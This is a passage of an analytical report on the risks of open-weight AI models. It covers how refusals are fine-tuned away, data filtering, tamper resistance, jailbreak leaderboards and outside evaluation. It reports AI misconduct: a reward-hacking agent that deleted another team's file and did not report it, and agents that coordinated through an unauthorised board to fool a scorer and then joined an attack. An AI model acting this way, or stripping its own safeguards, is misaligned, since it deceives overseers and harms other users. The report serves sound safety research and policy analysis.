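The restricted tiers would preserve some benefits of openness better than others. A university team could still study a model in a sandbox, but a sandbox wouldn't help a bank that wanted to keep customer records on its own machines. If 500 approved researchers could download the weights and one of them leaked them, the model would in effect be open to everyone, and the developer couldn't reverse that.

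The proposal also needs standards that most developers accept. In a later article, the Centre for Future Generations wrote that release decisions still rest solely on developers' own judgment. It criticised OpenAI for justifying the release of gpt-oss partly on the grounds that the model was no more dangerous than existing ones. Under that reasoning, each new release can raise the level of danger that the next developer treats as normal.

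Özcan and colleagues differ from the signatories of the July open letter mainly over the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety first and warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The difference matters most when there is little evidence either way. If nobody knew how well a model's safeguards resisted fine-tuning, the signatories' approach would favour releasing the model, while Özcan and colleagues would hold it back or restrict access until someone had tested the safeguards.

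### Where the sides part

There is more agreement than the public argument suggests. Reflection and its fellow signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights, and Amodei accepts that many open models do more good than harm. Four questions still divide them:

- Do safeguards survive once anyone can download a model and retrain it? If they do, much of the case for concern falls away.
- Does outside access make open models safer? Researchers and defenders would have to gain more from it than attackers do.
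- How much risk does one more open model add? Beam could be dangerous and still add little if similar models are already available.
- What can governments monitor and regulate after release? They may still have some control over the companies that host a model and the people who misuse it, even if its developer has none.

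## Whether safeguards survive once a model can be downloaded

Most safeguards don't survive once a model can be downloaded, because anyone who has the weights can run it without filters and can train away its refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder to add back, because someone has to find it first. Researchers have shown this for one area of biology, in small models. The evidence is weaker for hacking. When the developer of one large open model removed hacking material from its training data, the model lost little of its hacking ability.

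### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can put a safeguard around the model (such as a filter), train one into its behaviour (such as a refusal), or limit what the model learns. For example, a model that had never seen the relevant virology papers might try to help someone grow a dangerous virus but get the steps wrong.

Whoever runs an open model decides whether to run filters with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by 22 researchers, says that releasing filters with an open model is valuable, but that users can trivially disable them.

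A model still has the knowledge behind an answer it refuses to give, so fine-tuning can stop it refusing without teaching it anything new. Thinking Machines cites research showing that refusals depend largely on the one pattern of internal activity that abliteration suppresses, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The company concludes that refusals can't be "a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release.

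If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker can't recover it by switching off a safeguard. They have to supply it, either by training the model on the right documents or by putting them in the prompt. How hard that is depends on how scarce the documents are and how much of them the model needs.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, to test what an attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a version that someone has altered.

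The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning system. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

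The researchers then trained the model to be more skilled at biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, penetration-testing tools and web access, but the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

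Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it. They did not give the three open models the hostile fine-tuning that gpt-oss received. Those models might have scored higher with it, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

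The training made a large difference in biology. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training on that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

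The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security.

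An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

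gpt-oss's refusals failed completely against this attacker, and OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that gpt-oss, even without refusals, was not capable enough to cross its threshold. That reasoning doesn't apply to a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models could reach High, and that developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely. They also acknowledged that a real attacker might do better than they had, for example with more training data or more elaborate tools.

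Few developers have published a test like this. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since described such a test of its two Inkling models. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than open models already available. Unlike OpenAI, the company does not describe any extra training in biology or hacking, so its test may have missed some of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

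### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halving the text it used from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests.

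O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models, and for others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

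The filter began with a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on such topics. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Many of the removed documents were harmless, since a paper on vaccines might use the same terms as one on weapons. A less strict version ran some of the flagged documents through a small language model to determine which to keep. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

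O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on material that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects.

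The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The models remained substantially resistant. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

O'Brien and colleagues tested one of those earlier methods, circuit breaking, in the same way. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It worked well until someone fine-tuned the model, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguard unintentionally. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same Wikipedia text did not restore their missing knowledge.

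The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

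It is unclear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. But a beginner may not understand the paper, and language models explain difficult text well. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a field might also be worse at searching it, as human beginners are, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

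The resistance to fine-tuning also looks weaker when measured in money rather than steps. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. An attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more. The main obstacle may be getting the documents to train on. The test that O'Brien and colleagues used and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than harmless substitutes. That would hold back an amateur more than a government weapons programme, which would have its own experts and documents.

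It is also unknown whether the method works in models the size of Beam. Thinking Machines calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as abusiveness, which don't depend on rare knowledge the way a difficult laboratory procedure does. Other researchers found that removing toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

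### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI reported a data-removal experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger model with about three trillion parameters (summarised in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to the company, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws with more training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

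Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received a program's source code, a runnable copy and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

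This evidence is useful because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard. It suggests that removing the data had a small effect. K3.1 Pro would have scored about 57 points higher than its predecessor with the data left in, and removing it reduced that gain by fewer than ten points.

Even that small effect may be partly chance. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If Moonshot's test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, and the results on two tasks could easily change in another run. The improvement on K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to dismiss as chance.

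The drop also doesn't show whether the safeguard would survive tampering. O'Brien and colleagues spent most of their effort trying to restore what they had removed, but the published accounts of Moonshot's test include no such attempt. Restoring hacking skill may be easier than restoring knowledge of biological threats, because security researchers publish a great deal about software flaws. Moonshot found some of this material in data it had collected for general purposes.

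Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model in simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new networks, though neither model completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The result shows that a model can still be very good at hacking after this kind of data removal, but it doesn't show how the version without the removal would have done.

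Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). A model that matches a closed one several months old is consistent with that aim. Because the limit is relative to the best closed models, it allows more hacking skill whenever they improve.

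Data removal may work less well for hacking than for biology. Much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works, which a model learns from particular documents. Exploiting a software flaw relies more on reading code closely, testing ideas and trying again, which are skills that coding models are trained in. Removing enough material to make a model bad at hacking might also make it bad at fixing bugs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for data filtering.

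### Methods that are still immature

Several other methods aim to make safeguards harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues consider most of them unready. The best known is tamper-resistant training, in which a developer alters a finished model to make it harder to restore harmful behaviour through later fine-tuning. Researchers who invent such methods often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers have attacked the same kinds of method, the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The more durable methods also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

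Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with rewritten biology papers. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Encryption could in principle let people download a model without being able to run it freely. The developer would release encrypted weights and keep the only means of preparing inputs, so every request would have to go through the developer. Existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Beam is thousands of times larger than that.

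The tests of these safeguards are immature too. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can compress it, cut parts out of it or merge it with another model, and a safeguard that withstands one of these changes may fail against another. Researchers have not agreed on which attacks a developer should try, or on whether to measure resistance in training steps, money or effort. A developer could therefore choose an easy attack, pass its own test and advertise the model as tamper-resistant.

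Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make this too expensive for most attackers. They doubt that anyone has achieved even that, since thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Later results from Thinking Machines, Moonshot and AISI do not contradict these views.

### Closed models get jailbroken too

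Supporters of open models fairly reply that the safeguards on closed models also fail. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are recent examples. If attackers can trick a closed model that is more capable than any open one into answering, then removing an open model's refusals may give them little that they don't already have. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals.

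Some closed models can also be fine-tuned. Their developers sell services that let customers train a model on their own data without receiving the weights, and researchers have used these services to weaken safeguards. The developer can inspect the training data and delete the altered model if it notices a problem, but attackers can try to disguise harmful data.

The objection is strongest when someone needs only a single answer, which they may get before anyone notices. It is weaker for a long hacking campaign, which might involve thousands of requests over several weeks. A jailbreak would have to keep working all that time while the developer monitored its use, whereas a fine-tuned private copy keeps complying.

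Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants American companies to release open models more aggressively, but also writes that attackers can make these models more useful by removing the safety training and adding skills. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because specialist teams would watch for attackers and block them.

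Published comparisons of hacking ability can hide this difference. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3 with closed American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they tested the closed models without the surrounding safeguards that the public versions have. The results therefore show what the closed models can do, and an ordinary customer would get less help from them. The gap between tested ability and the help a user would get was smaller for K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

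Developers of closed models can also fix problems that don't involve attackers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

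### What this means for Beam

Distilling safe behaviour from a second model, as Reflection did, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Nothing published about the method suggests that Beam's refusals would last longer under hostile fine-tuning than gpt-oss's did.

Beam's size offers some protection. The $100 attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter Deep Ignorance models would cost much more on Beam, because fine-tuning a model with 501 billion parameters takes far more computing power. But once one person has removed Beam's refusals and uploaded the altered weights, other people can use them without doing any training.

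It is not publicly known whether Reflection kept dangerous knowledge out of Beam. News coverage of the model doesn't mention any filtering of biology or hacking material from its training data. If Reflection did filter the data, the results from *Deep Ignorance* would be encouraging but hard to apply to Beam, which has more than 70 times as many parameters as the models in that study and trained on more than 40 times as much text. Beam's million-token context window would also let someone paste in papers containing the information that was filtered out.

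OpenAI's hacking results are a poor guide to Beam's hacking ability. The altered gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks with tools, and Reflection spent four weeks training Beam to do those tasks well. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro suggests that such training can also improve hacking. Beam may still not be a strong hacker, because K3.1 Pro is about six times larger and Reflection may have left security tasks out of Beam's training.

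A hostile fine-tuning test of Beam itself would be a better guide. Any research group with enough computing power has been able to run one since October 16, whether or not Reflection's safety report includes one.

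## Whether outside access makes open models safer

A search in early December 2026, seven weeks after Beam's release, found no published safety test of the model by anyone outside Reflection. Careful studies can take longer than that, so some may still be in progress. For now, the evidence on whether outside access makes a model safer comes from other models.

Access to weights could help in three ways: outsiders might find faults, someone might fix them, and defenders might use the model to protect their own systems. There is good evidence that weights help people find faults. It is much less clear that fixes reach the people who run the model, and only a few cases of defensive use are documented.

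### Finding faults with and without the weights

Outsiders can find serious faults in closed models too. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

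A researcher who tests a closed model can't be sure it will stay the same. The nonprofit SecureBio tracks which biology requests models refuse. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are adjusting their safeguards. If a closed model refuses 80 of 100 requests on Monday and 90 on Thursday, an outsider may not know whether the cause was a change to the model, a change to a filter, or chance. A downloaded copy of Beam changes only when its owner changes it, so another laboratory can repeat a test on the same version a year later.

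Researchers also have trouble working out which of a closed model's safeguards has failed. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. It couldn't tell how much of this was due to the companies' classifiers, because outsiders see only the combined effect of all the safeguards. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* then adapted the test for open classifiers, which the company could run on their own.

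With access to the weights, researchers can also study a model's internal activity. One discovery from this kind of research showed how fragile refusals are, but it also gave attackers an easy way to remove them, known as abliteration.

Researchers can also use a model's weights to check whether it is sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose to hide an ability. They often can't distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability by looking at the model's answers or running simple checks of its internal activity. Training the model on the task brings out a hidden ability more reliably, though it can also teach the ability to a model that lacked it. Anyone with the hardware can try this on Beam. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, but they decide what training to allow.

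Outsiders also don't need Reflection's permission to test Beam. A university team, for example, can run the model on its own machines without an account. On a closed service, someone who sends thousands of questions about nerve agents looks much like an attacker and may lose their account unless the developer has agreed to the test.

### Measuring what lies behind the safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and two colleagues at FAR.AI used this freedom to study what they call the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), they removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, by several methods. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests and tested their knowledge of hacking and dangerous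 biology and chemistry.

The gap widened as the models got larger. A large model that stops refusing may reveal a good deal of dangerous information that small models mostly lack.

It is hard to say where Beam would fall on this scale because it has more total parameters than any model in the study but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token. Dombrowski and colleagues published their tools, so another group could measure Beam's gap directly. An attacker could use the same tools to remove a model's safeguards, though people were already doing that before the tools were published.

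Outsiders usually can't make this measurement on a closed model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results from before and after they add safeguards, because either set alone can hide important risks. It also recommends that government AI security institutes get access to models without their safeguards. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to get that access to a closed model, but it could remove Beam's safeguards itself.

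### How much testing open models get

Outsiders are free to test open-weight models, but they may not do so. In July 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud wrote that independent safety studies of these models "barely exist". It had commissioned one from the company Superagent, which compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Opus did better than all three on standard tests and against automated attackers that adapted to the models' answers.

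Part of the difference came from what the models revealed in their written reasoning. For example, an open model might work through the harmful details in its reasoning, which the person running it can read, and then refuse in its final answer. Because a vendor paid for the study, its results warrant checking, and other researchers can do this for the three open models using the same weights.

A larger effort began on December 1, when the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

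Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks from someone seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The jailbreaks are either single messages or longer conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so lower is better. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, scored 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also closed, scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

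Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the competition held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, and 1,179 participants broke at least one model. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's mostly open-weight Nemotron family.

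These scores are less informative about open models than closed ones. If Beam scored 2%, that would show its refusals resisted jailbreaks well, but not that they would survive fine-tuning. The result could also depend on whether the testers ran Beam with a filter. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards between models, or between different ways of running them.

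The tracker's reward-hacking score is more useful for someone choosing an open model, because it measures how an agent behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Reward hacking means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

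Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the four open-weight models among the 20 tested scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The closed model GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, also closed, each scored 4.1%. But closed models also had the two worst scores, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

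Four open models are too few to support a general conclusion, and the scores are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the closed models' scores differ by far more than that. How a developer trains a model probably matters more for this kind of fault than whether it publishes the weights.

A reward-hacking score for Beam would be especially interesting because Reflection penalised the model in training for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a team that applies such a penalty "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes fewer tokens than doing the work. He said a very large amount of reinforcement learning had prevented this. Outside testers could check whether Beam had learned other shortcuts.

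Neither the tracker's front page nor Faisal's article mentions Beam, though one of the 78 reports may cover it. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, which has funded Reflection.

### Testing a foreign model

Open weights help testing most when a developer might not cooperate. A Chinese company could refuse to give a foreign government special access to a closed model, but it can't stop that government from testing a model whose weights are public.

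The American and British governments have both run hacking tests on Moonshot's Kimi models. Anyone with enough hardware can now check the results, whether or not Moonshot helped with the tests. A government that runs the weights on its own machines can also keep its test questions secret, which matters if they contain sensitive details about weapons.

American companies deciding whether to use Kimi benefit from these tests even if Moonshot ignores the findings. But neither government can make every user replace a faulty copy of the model.

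### Getting a fault fixed

Reflection and the signatories of the July open letter both compare open models with open-source software, but the comparison is weaker for fixing faults than for finding them. If a volunteer reports that a web server crashes when it receives an unusually long address, a programmer can add a few lines of code that reject such addresses. Other people can read the new lines and run a test that used to crash the server. The next update replaces the flawed code on every machine that installs it.

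Developers can rarely fix a fault in a language model by correcting a few lines of code. If Beam obeys hidden instructions in web pages, the cause may be spread across billions of parameters. Reflection would have to train the model on examples of ignoring such instructions, then check that the training worked on new examples and did not damage anything else. Even then, Beam might obey an instruction that was worded differently.

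The correction may also take a long time to reach users. A bank that fine-tuned the first version of Beam would have to repeat the fine-tuning and its own tests on the new one, and might reasonably put this off if the old version seemed to work. People also publish altered versions of open models, and a fix to the original does not automatically carry over to them. Companies keep using old copies of ordinary software too, but they can usually update a web server without rebuilding everything they have added to it.

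Outside testing can make Beam safer for its honest users without doing much about deliberate misuse. A bank that uses Beam has a strong reason to fix a fault that leaks its customers' records, but a criminal has no reason to install a safer version.

One advantage of open models is that users can change the model without waiting for the developer. The bank could fine-tune Beam to ignore hidden instructions and publish the improved weights. A customer who finds the same fault in a closed model can add a filter, but usually has to wait for the developer to change the model itself.

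Developers of closed models, however, can correct a problem for all users at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes monitoring and safeguards that block harmful use after release, and a process for responding to incidents.

That helps only if the developer makes the effort. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that leading developers already use. The safeguards on the two models cost under $300 to break, possibly because their developers had not adopted known methods.

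The developer of an open model also needs a way to learn what outsiders have found. OpenAI set one up for its content-checking model, gpt-oss-safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, it worked for months with ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools, to test the model and learn what developers needed. ROOST started a community for users of such models at the same time, and OpenAI planned to use researchers' feedback to improve gpt-oss-safeguard.

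Reflection's plans are less specific. In May 2026, five months before Beam's release, it advertised for an evaluation and safety manager whose job included establishing outside assessments and academic partnerships, so these were probably not fully in place then. In the later, undated advertisement, Reflection sought staff to monitor its hosted service and turn what they learn into "better safeguards for the whole ecosystem". These safeguards could help people who run Beam themselves, if they install them. It is not known whether Reflection has changed Beam in response to anything an outsider found.

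### Defenders who run the model themselves

The strongest example of defensive use is still Hugging Face's response to the July attack, when it turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude's safeguards blocked much of its analysis. A security team can't easily investigate an attack without showing a model the attacker's code, and a filter may have trouble distinguishing this from a request for help with an attack. Running a model on its own machines lets the team avoid this problem and keep the evidence private.

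Closed developers could solve part of this by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses less. Hugging Face would be easy to approve, but a small hospital without a security department might find it harder to qualify, or might not think of applying until an attack was under way. The hospital might also lack the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2 or Beam, and would then need another company's help whether it chose an open or a closed model.

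LatchBio's results suggest that biologists have a similar problem. If closed services refuse routine questions more often than risky ones, their safeguards hinder ordinary researchers, including some who work on vaccines, while letting some dangerous requests through. An open model that refuses less would help those researchers, but it would also help people with bad intentions.

There is less evidence that open models have led to fixes. Z.ai says its models found more than 2,400 security flaws, but someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and persuade people to install it. If a model finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, publishing the findings too early could help attackers more than defenders.

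A model that is good at attacking software can also help repair it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, can often turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working exploit. A defender could run that exploit against a corrected program to test the fix, but an attacker could use it on anyone who has not installed the fix. The benefit therefore depends partly on how quickly people update.

Open models also help with defence beyond hacking. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for platforms that don't have enough examples of a harm to train an ordinary classifier, and for cases where a well-explained decision matters more than a fast one. For instance, a dating site that noticed a new kind of scam could describe it in a policy and start checking messages the same day, without sending them to OpenAI.

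Reflection AI intends to build defensive tools for biology as well as cybersecurity, though its advertisement doesn't describe the biology tools. Like Laser, they would go only to teams the company has vetted. Part of Reflection's plan for defenders therefore depends on restricting access, as a closed developer would. It is unknown how many flaws Beam or Laser has helped repair.

Early access could give defenders a head start. Thinking Machines lists staged releases and support for defenders among its ways of preparing the world for an open model. If Reflection gave Beam to maintainers of widely used software during its eleven-day preview, they could have used it to look for flaws in their code before attackers had the weights. Reflection described the early users only as a select group, so it is unclear whether any of them did this.

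### Outside evaluators at closed companies

Developers of closed models can reply that they also let in outsiders, who see things that can't be learned from a model's weights. In the best example, after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. According to the report, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a cybersecurity test scored their work, so that they could fool the scorer.

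The investigators learned this from OpenAI's records of what the agents had written and done. They could not have learned it from the weights alone, because running the same models elsewhere would not recreate those conversations. If something similar happened while Reflection was training Beam, people who downloaded the model could not find out from its weights alone.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and scope, excluding earlier training incidents, a later compromise of its own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The first visit lasted only two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice after they raised questions about how the company had compiled the data and whether it was complete. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

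Both leading American developers have since made longer-term arrangements. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

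| | Public access to a closed model | Downloaded weights | Invited evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test | Anyone with an account, within the developer's terms | Anyone with enough computing power | People the developer chooses |
| Repeat tests on the same version | Not guaranteed | Yes | If the developer agrees |
| Study internal activity or remove safeguards | Very limited | Yes | If the developer agrees |
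| See training records, usage logs or unreleased models | No | No | Within the agreed scope |
| Publish without the developer's approval | Usually | Yes | Often, but with possible redactions or delays |

Open weights make it easier to check a company's claims about a finished model than invited evaluations do, because even critics the company would never invite can repeat the tests. But invited evaluators can better investigate what happens inside the company, including problems with unreleased models.

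Anyone can test Beam's weights, but only Reflection can show an evaluator the full training data, the reinforcement learning records and the faults its red-teamers found before release. In its advertisement, Reflection mentions working with outside evaluators on tests before release, but not whether they can see any of this material.

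## How much risk one more open model adds

Beam probably adds little to what a malicious user could already do, because stronger open models were available to download before Reflection released it. But that conclusion rests mostly on general test scores, which are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. It also depends on what a user would choose without Beam, since a criminal could use a Chinese open model but a bank that bans Chinese models could not.

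### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with the tools already available, and a 12% chance once Beam is released. Beam's marginal risk to that hospital is two percentage points. If the amateur would have done just as well with GLM-5.2, the marginal risk is zero, no matter how good Beam is at hacking.

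*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, applies the idea of marginal risk to open models. Under its framework, researchers start with a specific threat, such as phishing emails sent to hospital staff, and work out how common it would be without open models and how well existing defences would cope. They then look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. The paper found that existing research on several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

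The NTIA used the same approach in its report that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It also considered marginal benefits, as supporters of Beam must. If Beam adds little risk because stronger open models exist, it also adds little for defenders who can already use those models. Its main benefits would be lower costs and an option for organisations that won't use Chinese models.

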